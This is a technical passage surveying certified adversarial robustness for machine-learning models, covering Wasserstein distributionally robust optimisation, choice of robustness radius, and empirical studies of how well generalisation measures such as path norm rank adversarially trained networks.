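Computing φ_λ still requires finding a worst case, which is hard for ReLU networks. Sinha and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using smooth activation functions and a large λ. If the penalty for moving an input is λ times the squared distance, a large enough λ makes the penalty grow faster than a smooth loss can curve upwards. The penalised loss then has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. A large λ corresponds to a small radius, so the method certifies only small to moderate robustness. With a smaller λ, gradient ascent may stop short of the true maximum, so the result may underestimate the worst case, as a PGD estimate may.

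Training uses one fixed λ, and this decides where the certificate is tight. In the example above, at a price of 5, the adversary gains by moving every nearby example and loses by moving any distant one. Its moves have an average cost of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which Sinha and colleagues call the achieved level of robustness. At that radius the certificate is exact, apart from sampling error, and at other radii it is too high:

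| Radius ρ | Exact worst-case error | Certificate at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 35% |

For a fixed λ, the certificate is a straight line in the radius ρ, while the exact worst-case risk is a concave curve that touches the line at the radius achieved in training. An engineer who trains with a fixed λ therefore learns only afterwards at which radius the certificate is tightest. Recomputing the certificate with a lower λ makes it tighter at larger radii, as long as the search for the maximum remains reliable.

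Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss on test data in two experiments. One used synthetic points in the plane, labelled by their distance from the origin, and a network with hidden layers of four and two units. The other used a convolutional network on MNIST. They describe the certificate as almost tight near the achieved level. But they left Cₙ out of the plots, which therefore compare a worst-case loss on training data with one on test data. The close match is good evidence of a small robust generalisation gap on these two problems, but it doesn't show that the full bound is small. On MNIST, the penalised loss had the required single peak for only 98% of the training examples.

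The missing term can be very large. For a model with p parameters, Cₙ contains a part that grows like √(p/n). For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images, √(p/n) is about 4.5, before multiplying by constants whose values the theorem does not give. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

They also offer a version without Cₙ. Duality holds for any distribution, including the one that puts equal weight on m test examples, so

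$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{c(z,z_j)\le\rho}\ell(z)\;\le\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_{\mathrm{test}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(z)\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi_\lambda(z_j).$$

The left-hand side is the loss when an adversary attacks each test example separately. With squared distance as the cost, it covers attacks up to distance √ρ. If the invented classifier's examples were a test set, the three quantities at ρ = 0.005 and λ = 5 would be 5%, 10% and 12.5%. More than half of the 12.5% would come from giving the adversary a budget shared across examples and from using a λ that does not suit the radius. The inequality also covers only these m examples, and extending it to new data requires a confidence term.

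Small radii also suited Sinha and colleagues' method in practice. On MNIST, all the training methods they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Theirs matched or beat the others against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

### How fast the loss can rise

A cruder robustness cost is Lip·ρ, where Lip is the largest slope of the loss anywhere. Computing it requires no search, but like the separate term for linear classifiers, it is often much too large. Replacing Lip with the average slope at the training examples gives a closer estimate for very small ρ, but the result is no longer an upper bound.

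*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) keeps the guarantee and uses more of the shape of the loss. For each training example, let Δ(t) be the most that the loss can rise when the adversary moves the example by at most t. The method takes the largest Δ(t) over the sample at each t and finds the lowest concave curve on or above these values. The adversary can add at most the height of this curve at ρ to the empirical risk. The curve has to be concave because the adversary may move some examples far and others not at all, and the average of a concave curve's heights at those distances is at most its height at the average distance.

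This works even for a loss that counts mistakes, whose slope is unbounded. In the running example, Δ jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 0.1 for the most vulnerable examples, and the concave curve is 10t up to that point. At ρ = 0.005 the bound is 5% + 5% = 10%, which is exact. At ρ = 0.05 it is 55%, compared with a true worst case of 19%, because the bound treats the whole sample as being as vulnerable as the worst 10%. Chu also gives a lower bound, which averages over the examples instead of taking the largest, and is 5.9% and 14.3% at these two radii. A wide gap between the two bounds therefore shows that the upper bound has become unreliable.

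For deep networks the exact curve is too hard to compute, so Chu bounds each layer's curve separately and combines the bounds. The gain over slope-based bounds comes from layers that saturate. If the inputs of a sigmoid layer each change by at most t, an output can change by at most σ(t/2) − σ(−t/2), where σ is the sigmoid function. For t = 1 this is 0.245, barely below the slope-based bound of 0.25, but for t = 10 it is 0.99 instead of 2.5. On a regression task with real data, Chu found the combined score tighter than the slope-based certificates.

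The form of the budget matters as much as its size, the radius ρ. With a squared loss and a budget on average distance, the worst-case risk of a linear regression is infinite at every positive radius. Moving a fraction q of the data by ρ/q uses up the budget but raises the average loss in proportion to q(ρ/q)² = ρ²/q, which grows without limit as q shrinks. With a budget on average squared distance, the worst-case risk is finite. If every radius gives an absurd bound, the problem may therefore be the form of the budget rather than the radius.

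### A radius large enough for sampling error

Chu's certificate and the first half of Sinha and colleagues' bound both compare the worst case with the training sample. To bound the true risk, one can choose a radius ρ large enough that the true distribution lies within ρ of the sample, instead of adding a complexity term. The worst-case risk around the sample is then an upper bound on the true risk.

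The older rule for choosing ρ follows this reasoning literally. In high dimension, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many examples. With the 784 pixels of MNIST, no realistic amount of data would be enough to halve it. A radius set this way barely shrinks as the sample grows, and the model protects against changes far larger than sampling error.

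Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, show that under certain conditions a radius of order 1/√n is enough for the generalisation bound to hold. The bound only has to hold for the losses of the models under consideration, whereas the older rule requires the sample to resemble its source in every respect. For a small radius ρ, the adversary raises a model's average loss by roughly ρ times the typical slope of the loss. This increase has to exceed the sampling error of the average, which is of order 1/√n in any dimension. For example, if the loss of one fixed model has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a typical slope of 0.5, then with 10,000 examples the standard error is 0.003, and a radius of 0.012 adds 0.006, or two standard errors. Covering a whole class of models requires a larger constant,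 but the radius still shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

Gao's bounds had already removed the dependence on dimension, but as Azizian and colleagues explain, they contain extra error terms that vanish only if the radius shrinks to zero. Their own theorem lets the radius ρ stay fixed as n grows, so part of the radius can protect against a real distribution shift. If sampling error takes up ρₙ of the radius, the guarantee covers every distribution within √(ρ(ρ − ρₙ)) of the true one. A radius of 0.10 with ρₙ = 0.02 still protects against shifts of up to 0.089.

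The theorem also places an upper limit on the radius ρ. Once the radius is large enough for the adversary to move all the data to the inputs where a model's loss is highest, the worst-case risk equals the maximum loss and no longer depends on the data. Azizian and colleagues call the smallest radius at which this happens to any model in the class the critical radius, and they require ρ to stay below about half of it. Above the critical radius, the bound can't be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one with the same maximum loss.

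An engineer can get a rate from these results but can't calculate a number, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution. The proof also assumes losses with smooth derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks and the zero-one loss.

### Theory and cross-validation in quantile regression

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, do give the constants for one model. Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile of an outcome, such as the demand that a shop will exceed on only one day in ten. The loss charges α per unit when the prediction is too low and 1 − α when it is too high, so α = 0.9 targets the 90th percentile. With a budget on average squared distance, the best robust model has the same slopes β as ordinary quantile regression with the added penalty

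$$\rho\,\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\;\|(\beta,-1)\|_2.$$

The radius is therefore a regularisation strength in another guise, and one can tune it in the same way.

Their theorem guarantees that the worst-case risk around the sample exceeds the true risk when ρ falls roughly as 1/√n, but the constant is very large. With 30 features and α = 0.9, as in their comparison with ordinary regularisation, the constant includes the factor 9 × 360 × √32, or about 18,300, so the radius is more than 180 with 10,000 examples. The penalty then adds at least 0.3 × 180 = 54 to the bound, whereas the best possible predictor has an expected loss of about 0.18 if the noise has standard deviation 1.

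To see which radii work in practice, Zhang, Mao and Wang tried values from 0.001 to 2.0 on simulated data, with between 10 and 10,000 training examples and 100 repetitions. They recorded three radii at each sample size. The first was chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the sample and measures the loss on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The second gave the lowest loss on 10,000 test examples. The third was the smallest radius at which the worst-case risk around the sample exceeded the test loss in at least 95% of the repetitions.

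All three fell approximately as 1/√n, or about 32-fold over the whole range. So the theory gives the right rate, but its radius at 10,000 examples is at least 90 times the largest value tried. Bringing the theoretical radius down to 2.0 would take more than 80 million examples. For this model, cross-validation is the practical way to set the radius, and the theorem is mainly useful for rescaling a tuned value when the sample grows.

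The training objective also cannot distinguish a robust model from an ordinarily regularised one at equal radius. The two models have the same slopes and the same minimised objective, but different intercepts. In simulations with 50 examples and α = 0.9, the correct intercept was 6.41, while the regularised model's averaged 4.44 and the robust model's 7.21. The robust model had the lower test loss with 50 and 100 examples, because the loss penalises predicting too low nine times as heavily as predicting too high.

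In these experiments, the training and test data came from the same distribution. Cross-validation measures the loss on data from the same distribution as the sample, so it can help choose a radius that protects against sampling error, but not one that protects against a distribution shift absent from the sample.

### A radius for a known shift

A larger radius ρ gives the adversary more options, so it never lowers a bound on worst-case risk. Minimising such a bound over ρ would therefore always select ρ = 0, which gives no protection. Choosing a radius for a distribution shift requires a bound on the error in the environment where the model will run.

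Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound of this kind. The training data come from a source distribution S, and the model will face a target distribution T at Wasserstein distance s from it. Let J_S and J_T be the lowest expected losses that any model in the class can reach on each, and let L limit the slope of the loss with respect to the data. If f is the model that DRO selects with radius ρ, then with high probability

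$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\,\ell(f)-J_T\;\le\;L\max(0,\,s-\rho)+\Lambda(\rho)+(J_S-J_T)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The sensitivity term L·max(0, s − ρ) accounts for the part of the shift that the radius does not cover. The regularisation penalty Λ(ρ) is the amount by which an adversary with radius ρ could raise the source risk of the best source model. It grows with ρ and applies even if the shifts it guards against never happen. The remainder does not depend on the radius.

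If L = 1, s = 0.3 and Λ(ρ) = 0.4ρ, the two terms that depend on the radius add up to:

| Radius ρ | Sensitivity to shift | Regularisation penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In general, the sum is lowest at ρ = s. Each unit of radius up to s removes L from the sensitivity term and adds at most L to the penalty, and any radius beyond s removes nothing more. By this bound, the radius should therefore equal the size of the shift when that size is known, which is the rule Li and colleagues adopt.

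The rule's gain depends on the penalty. If the best source model is already as sensitive as L allows, then Λ(ρ) = Lρ, and the sum stays at Ls for every radius up to s. Li and colleagues work through such a case, in which the loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and all the source data have z = 1. Ordinary training and DRO with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1, and the bound for DRO is never below that of ordinary training.

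No rule for choosing the radius can work reliably without information about the shift. With the numbers in the table, the target might equal the source in one deployment and lie 0.3 away in another. The training data look the same in both, so any rule based on them must pick the same radius. According to the bound, the best radius is 0 in the first deployment and 0.3 in the second, so any single choice is wrong for at least one of them. Li and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. Information about the shift has to come from outside the sample, as a size, a direction or, in group-based DRO, a list of groups.

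Their simulations test the rule on a shop that stocks two products. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and each unsold unit costs 1. Average demand shifts by a known amount in one of 500 random directions. With the matching radius, DRO leads the shop to order more of the product whose shortages cost more. This lowers the loss considerably when demand for that product rises and raises it somewhat when demand for the other rises. DRO's advantage over ordinary training grows with the size of the shift, though not in every direction.

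DRO also did better overall than robust satisficing, a method that fixes an acceptable loss and minimises how fast the expected loss can rise above it as the distribution shifts. Robust satisficing did worse overall than ordinary training when it was given only the size of the shift. These simulations use a weaker adversary than the theorem does, because theirs can only shift the average demand. Against the theorem's adversary, DRO for this loss reduces to ordinary training.

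Li and colleagues then supposed that the shop knows the direction of the shift but misjudges its size, with guesses between a third and four times the true value. When demand rose mainly for the product whose shortages cost less, DRO did worse than ordinary training if the overestimate was large, and the gap widened as the overestimate grew. In another simulation, ten stores ordered stock before a rise in demand and could place emergency orders later at 30 per unit. When early orders cost 5 per unit, DRO with too large a radius led to so much early stock that it cost substantially more than ordinary training. At 20 per unit the radius mattered less, because the higher price limited early orders. Robust satisficing had a lower cost than DRO when the guess was far too small and early orders were cheap. An engineer who chooses a large radius to be safe can therefore do worse than with ordinary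 training.

### Comparing robustness levels under one attack

The radius used in training can differ from the radius used to judge the result. An engineer can choose the attack that matters, train several models at different radii, and compare bounds on their risk under that attack. The comparison is then fair, and the model with the lowest bound may be one trained at a larger or a smaller radius.

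In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) bound the adversarial risk of support vector regression, which fits a band around a curve and makes a mistake when an outcome falls outside the band. After training, they count the training examples that the adversary could push out of the band or that touched its edge during training. The number that touched the edge measures how closely the band has adapted to the sample. If the count is k out of n examples, their theorem gives an interval around k/n that contains the adversarial risk with confidence 1 − β, whatever the data distribution. It needs no test data or complexity term for the whole class.

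In one experiment they had 500 noisy points on a curve, and the adversary could move each point anywhere within a small disc. They trained with a strong or a weak penalty on points outside the band. Protected training added four points on the edge of each disc, or of a disc 1.5 times as wide. With β = 0.0001 they obtained these results:

| Penalty | Protection in training | Half-width of band | Count | Interval for adversarial risk |
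|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 0.377 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Weak | None | 0.200 | 67 | 7.2% to 22% |
| Strong | Full disc | 0.426 | 7 | 0% to 5.5% |
| Weak | Full disc | 0.247 | 32 | 2.5% to 13% |
| Strong | Enlarged disc | 0.460 | 4 | At most 4.4% |

These bounds are small enough to be informative, and having lower limits as well as upper ones makes them more useful for model selection. The unprotected model with the weak penalty has a risk of at least 7.2%, and the protected model with the strong penalty has a risk of at most 5.5%, so the protected model has the lower risk. Other pairs of models have overlapping intervals, so the bounds can't be used to rank them.

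By the union bound, the intervals for h candidates all hold together with confidence at least 1 − hβ, which is 99.95% for the five models above. The engineer can then pick the model with the lowest upper limit and still rely on that limit, provided the list of candidates did not depend on the data. Adding candidates raises the upper limit only slightly, because the bound depends on β only through its logarithm. Comparing 100 models at a total failure probability of 0.0001 requires a β of 0.000001. For a count of 7, this adds about 1.7 percentage points to a simplified upper limit that Campi and colleagues give.

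Selecting by this bound alone would favour the model with the enlarged disc, which also has the widest band. An infinitely wide band would have zero risk but be useless, so the engineer also has to decide how much extra width to accept for a lower risk. The method applies to models trained by solving an optimisation problem of a particular form, including other support vector methods. Computing the count requires checking whether the adversary's whole region fits inside the band. This is a tractable convex problem for linear models with common norms, but it can be hard for curved ones. Campi and colleagues suggest testing a fine grid of points in those cases, though the grid may miss a successful attack and so make the count too low.

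## Whether bound terms rank trained models correctly

Most error bounds for deep robust networks are far above 100%, so an engineer can use them only if their terms rank candidate models correctly. No theorem guarantees this. Researchers test it by training many networks, computing a complexity term for each, and comparing the resulting ranking with measured results. They call this term a generalisation measure rather than a bound because it usually keeps the main part of a bound, such as a product of weight norms, and omits constants and smaller terms.

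### Kendall's τ

The usual score for such a ranking is Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, one checks whether the model with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. τ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Measure | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 points |
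| B | 1 | 20 points |
| C | 3 | 30 points |
| D | 4 | 40 points |

Four models form six pairs. B has a lower measure than A but a larger gap, so the two rankings order A and B differently. They order the other five pairs the same way, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ordered the same way is (1 + τ)/2, which is 67.5% when τ is 0.35.

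τ is only a rough guide to how well a measure selects. In the table, the one mistake is at the top, so choosing the lowest measure picks B, whose gap is twice A's. If the measure had confused C and D instead, τ would still be 0.67, but the choice would be right. τ also gives a pair of nearly equal models the same weight as a pair that differ by 30 points.

### Two tests on ordinary training

The methods for these tests come from work on ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues based their main analysis on 2,187 networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They varied seven settings, with three options each, and trained one network for every combination. The settings were depth, width, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone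 could have predicted the generalisation gap.

A single τ computed over all the networks can be misleading, because one setting may account for most of it. In this collection, deeper networks had smaller gaps. A measure that ranked networks correctly by depth, but ordered those of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also varied one setting at a time. For example, they computed τ for three networks that differed only in learning rate. They averaged the results over all combinations of the other settings, and then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this controlled test.

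Path norm did fairly well, with 0.373 overall and 0.311 on the controlled test. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds in an image of ones, and adds up the outputs, which gives a sum over all the paths through the network. A bound based on the product of spectral norms scored −0.537 and −0.434, so it tended to rank networks in the wrong order. It rose with depth while the gap fell. One of the best measures, with 0.484 and 0.516, was the sharpness of the loss under the worst small change to the weights, with the change scaled to the size of each weight. Even a ranking by the true gap, with random noise of 2 percentage points added, scored only 0.714, because many networks had nearly equal gaps.

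In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues object to the averaging. A measure that is right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in a tenth averages 90%, but an engineer whose candidates differ in the tenth way will pick the worse model every time. They therefore scored each measure by its worst case. They defined an environment as two training recipes that differ in one setting, such as a depth of three layers or four. They trained each recipe with ten random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks, and counted how often the measure was wrong about which network had the larger generalisation gap. They discarded environments in which the gap changed by less than the random noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width.

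They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong for every pair. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. But many measures failed in most of the environments that varied depth.

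Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a valid norm bound can be a poor guide. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions, so its norm cannot cause its errors. The norm of a trained classifier reflects how the data and the training method interacted. It can track the risk while that interaction stays the same, but it may stop doing so when the engineer changes the method.

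In both studies, nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the gap was almost equal to the risk, and a measure that ranked the networks by one also ranked them by the other. This does not hold in adversarial training, where networks differ widely in how well they fit attacked training images.

### 1,344 networks under attack

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, repeated the exercise for robust learning. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied eight settings:

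- the architecture: ResNet18 or one of two wide residual networks
- the training method: ordinary training, standard adversarial training, or its variants TRADES and MART
- the number of attack steps in training: 1 or 10
- the optimiser: plain SGD, or adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the weights during training
- the batch size: 32, 64, 128 or 256
- the use of image augmentation, of extra data, and of early stopping

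Every network was attacked with 10 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The robust generalisation gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none got more than about 65% of the attacked test images right.

The table gives τ between several measures and the robust generalisation gap. For the right-hand column, Kim and colleagues computed τ separately for each architecture and averaged the three values.

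| Measure | τ, all networks | τ, same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Training loss on attacked images | −0.78 | −0.78 |

The spectral-norm product, which appears in the PAC-Bayes bound for fixed robust networks, is almost unrelated to the gap, even within one architecture. The Frobenius-norm product, which appears in the Rademacher bound, does better, but with a rank correlation of 0.37 it still ranks nearly a third of the model pairs incorrectly.

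PAC-Bayes flatness has the highest positive score in the table, but it can score well just by separating networks that resist the attack from networks that do not. The measure is the reciprocal of the largest random noise in the weights that raises the error by less than 10 percentage points. If a network already misclassifies every attacked image, no amount of noise can raise its error, so the measure is very low. Such a network's gap is also zero, as it was for the ordinarily trained VGG-19. To check for this effect, Kim and colleagues kept only networks whose training loss on attacked images was at most 1.5 (guessing among ten classes gives 2.3). The τ of PAC-Bayes flatness dropped from 0.59 to 0.26, while that of path norm rose from 0.35 to 0.63.

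Other flatness measures had little relation to the gap, or a relation opposite to the one expected. Without early stopping, networks at flatter points of the loss often had larger gaps. The sharpness measures that had looked promising for ordinary training were therefore of little help in robust training.

### Large spreads and Simpson's paradox

When Kim and colleagues varied one setting at a time, as Jiang and colleagues had done, the average τ values had very large standard deviations. For path norm and the number of attack steps, the average τ was 0.38 and the standard deviation was 0.92.

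Part of this spread comes from having so few options per setting. The number of attack steps has only two, so each comparison involves a single pair and its τ must be 1 or −1. An average τ of 0.38 means that 69% of the pairs agreed, which always gives a standard deviation of about 0.92. With three options, even a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.64, only slightly above path norm's 0.59 when the architecture varied. The large spreads are therefore weaker evidence of erratic behaviour than they seem. But they still matter to an engineer choosing between two candidates, who gets only one comparison. If the candidates differ only in the number of attack steps, path norm ranks them wrongly 31% of the time.

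Kim and colleagues also blame Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. These invented numbers show how it can arise:

| | Measure | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three small networks | 60, 70, 80 | 30, 40, 50 points |
| Three large networks | 150, 160, 170 | 15, 25, 35 points |

The measure ranks networks of the same size perfectly, so τ is 1 within each size. It misorders eight of the nine pairs that mix sizes, because the large networks have higher measures but mostly smaller gaps. Over all 15 pairs, it orders seven correctly and eight incorrectly, which makes τ about −0.07. An engineer who picked the network with the lowest measure would get a gap of 30 points when a network with a gap of 15 was available.

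The Frobenius-norm product behaves similarly. Its logarithm runs from about 50 to 100 for ResNet18 and from about 140 to 200 for one of the wide networks, so a comparison between the two mostly reflects their architectures. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer to fix one setting and let the other seven vary, the reverse of the earlier method. Each τ then covers hundreds of networks and shows under which settings a measure works. With the architecture fixed, the τ of the Frobenius-norm product doubles to 0.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the three architectures. Boundary thickness, a kind of margin measured along the line from an image to an attacked copy, tracks the gap well among networks from standard adversarial training, but not when networks trained with TRADES and MART are included.

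The problem is worse among public models. Kim and colleagues computed the measures for more than 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These networks come from many research groups and differ in far more than eight settings. The τ between path norm and the gap was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100. Among networks with the same architecture, it rose to 0.24 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and to 0.55 on CIFAR-100. An engineer choosing between downloaded models of different architectures would therefore learn almost nothing from their path norms. The training loss on attacked images and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input were still clearly related to the gap on all three datasets.

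### Why a small gap is the wrong target

An engineer wants low worst-case risk, and the gap is only one part of it. Three invented models show how badly the gap alone can mislead:

| Model | Robust error, training | Robust error, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| G | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| H | 5% | 45% | 40 points |

Model H has the largest gap but the lowest risk. Selecting for a small gap ranks the three models from highest risk to lowest.

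Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis using robust accuracy on test images instead of the gap. A complexity term that helps selection should be lower for the more robust of two networks, so its τ with robust accuracy should be negative. The right-hand column gives each τ as the share of pairs in which the network with the lower value is more robust, ignoring ties.

| Measure | τ with robust test accuracy | Correct choices |
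|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.02 | 49% |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.15 | 57.5% |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.07 | 46.5% |
| PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images | 0.61 | 19.5% |
| Change in output under attack | −0.45 | 72.5% |
| Training loss on attacked images | −0.58 | 79% |

Path norm's score drops from 0.35 to 0.02, which is no better than chance. PAC-Bayes flatness ranks gaps better than the other complexity terms, but it selects the less robust network in four pairs out of five because its values are lowest for networks that had no robustness to begin with.

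The conflict is clearest for the training loss on attacked images. Networks with a lower loss tend to have larger gaps but also to be more robust on test images, so selecting for small gaps would favour a high training loss, while selecting for low risk would favour a low one. The same conflict arises for the change in output under attack, measured as the divergence between a network's predictions on clean and attacked training images. Its τ is −0.45 with both the gap and the robust accuracy.

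Low training loss is not a sufficient rule either. The most robust networks had losses between about 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, and lowering the loss further seemed to do harm. A complexity term would be useful here to indicate when a better fit no longer lowers risk.

One of Kim and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring this. They grouped networks by their training loss on attacked images, in steps of 0.1, and computed τ between each measure and the gap within each group. Networks in the same group fit the attacked training images about equally well, so the one with the smaller gap will usually have the lower risk too. Path norm averaged 0.25, so it ordered 62.5% of pairs correctly. The Frobenius-norm product averaged 0.11, the spectral-norm product 0.10 and PAC-Bayes flatness on attacked images −0.19. The strongest relation was with the input gradient, at −0.35, so networks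 with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps. This is a problem for bounds that penalise a steep loss, since a lower penalty went with a larger gap in this test.

The gap is also much easier to predict than the risk. For networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the gap, using that loss and one other measure at a time. These formulas explained between 86% and 91% of the variation in the gap, but formulas fitted in the same way to robust test accuracy explained only between 4% and 48%. Some of the success with the gap follows from its definition as test error minus training error. If the candidates all have a robust test error near 50%, the gap is roughly 50% minus the training error, so any measure that tracks the training error will predict the gap. A high τ with the gap may therefore be weak evidence that a measure predicts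 robust error on new data.

Kim and colleagues ranked networks by single measures and by fitted formulas, so their experiments do not test a complete bound, which is the sum of training error and a complexity term with the constants that a theorem prescribes. But with the known constants, this sum would rank deep networks no better. Differences in training error of a few percentage points are negligible next to complexity terms of 10⁹ or more, so the complexity term alone determines the order. An engineer who shrinks the constant to make the two terms comparable loses the guarantee and has to choose the new constant by experiment.

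The figures also depend on a fairly weak attack, PGD with 10 steps. It can miss harmful perturbations, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, on all their networks would take at least a year on six graphics processors. On 30 RobustBench models, the gaps measured with the two attacks lay almost on a straight line, with two exceptions. The broad pattern would probably hold under a stronger attack, but an engineer comparing two particular models could still be dealing with an exception.

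### Measures that change while the error stays the same

A measure can also rank models wrongly because it changes with details of training that hardly affect the error. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis argue this in *Position*, which first appeared in October 2025. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate.

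With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, path norm was around 10⁵ on the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced path norm to around 0.1, and it no longer rose or fell consistently as the sets grew. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, path norm was back between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Test error barely changed across these settings, so an engineer who compared the networks by path norm would in effect be choosing an optimiser, with no gain in accuracy.

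Zhang and Louis compared pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point. They used two datasets, three architectures, two optimisers and seven learning rates. In a typical pair, one path norm was 2.9 times the other. The product of Frobenius norms differed by a factor of about 10²⁰, and the product of spectral norms by about 10²⁸. A PAC-Bayes measure that scales the noise to the size of each weight differed by only 9%.

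Stability alone does not make a measure useful. The number of parameters is stable when the architecture is fixed, but Jiang and colleagues found that it ranked their networks in the wrong direction (τ = −0.175). Zhang and Louis also describe stability as necessary but not sufficient.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside most modern networks, partly explain the large swings. If every layer's output passes through such a rescaling, multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that such a network makes the same predictions at every step whether it is trained with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay or with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay. In the second case, the weights are larger by a factor that keeps growing. In their experiment on MNIST, strengthening this effect raised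 path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while the test error hardly changed.

Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can find different functions. They object to measures that change a great deal when the predictions and the error do not.

### A bound on functions instead of weights

Zhang and Louis make an exception for a PAC-Bayes bound that ignores the trained weights. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights labels all n training examples correctly. If the architecture favours functions that fit the data, p is relatively large. For two classes, and for a function drawn at random from those that fit the training set, the error R satisfies

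$$-\log(1-R)\;<\;\frac{\log(1/p)+\log n+2\log(1/\delta)}{n-1},$$

with one δ for an unlucky training sample and the other for an unlucky draw of the function. Suppose n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and log(1/p) = 1,500. The right-hand side is then about 0.152, and the error is below 14.1%. The probability p itself is far too small to estimate by drawing random networks, so Zhang and Louis approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide networks with random weights.

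The bound tracked the difficulty of the data well. On a two-class version of MNIST, a fully connected network had a test error of about 3%, and the bound was 14.2%. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way changes nothing for such a network, and the bound stayed at 14.2%. Rearranging the training and test images independently, which destroys the useful signal, raised the error to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. For a ResNet-50 in the same series of tests, path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule.

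This stability greatly limits the bound's use for model selection. The bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it gives the same value to every network of one architecture, whatever the optimiser, learning rate or training method. It could help an engineer choose between architectures, but not between training recipes. It also applies to a randomly drawn function, not to the deployed network. The Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, in which a network of ordinary width adapts its internal representations to the data, and it may poorly describe networks trained with heavy augmentation.

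### What carries over to robust training

Zhang and Louis used ordinary training and measured error on unattacked images, but their argument about scale also applies to robust networks. If scaling up the weights leaves the predictions unchanged on every input, including attacked ones, the robust error stays fixed while any complexity term that depends on the raw size of the weights grows. The norm-based bounds for robust networks divide by the margin, but this does not cancel the growth, because normalisation keeps the margin fixed as well.

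The effects of changing the optimiser or the learning rate carry over less directly to adversarial training. In ordinary training these changes made little difference to the error, so the change in path norm looked like a fault. In adversarial training, the training recipe has a large effect on the gap, so a good measure should change too. Kim and colleagues found that path norm does change, but often in the wrong direction.

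The function-space bound would lose most of its usefulness in robust learning. It could not distinguish an adversarially trained network from an ordinary one of the same architecture, and that difference matters most under attack. It also assumes zero training error, which many adversarially trained networks do not reach on attacked images.

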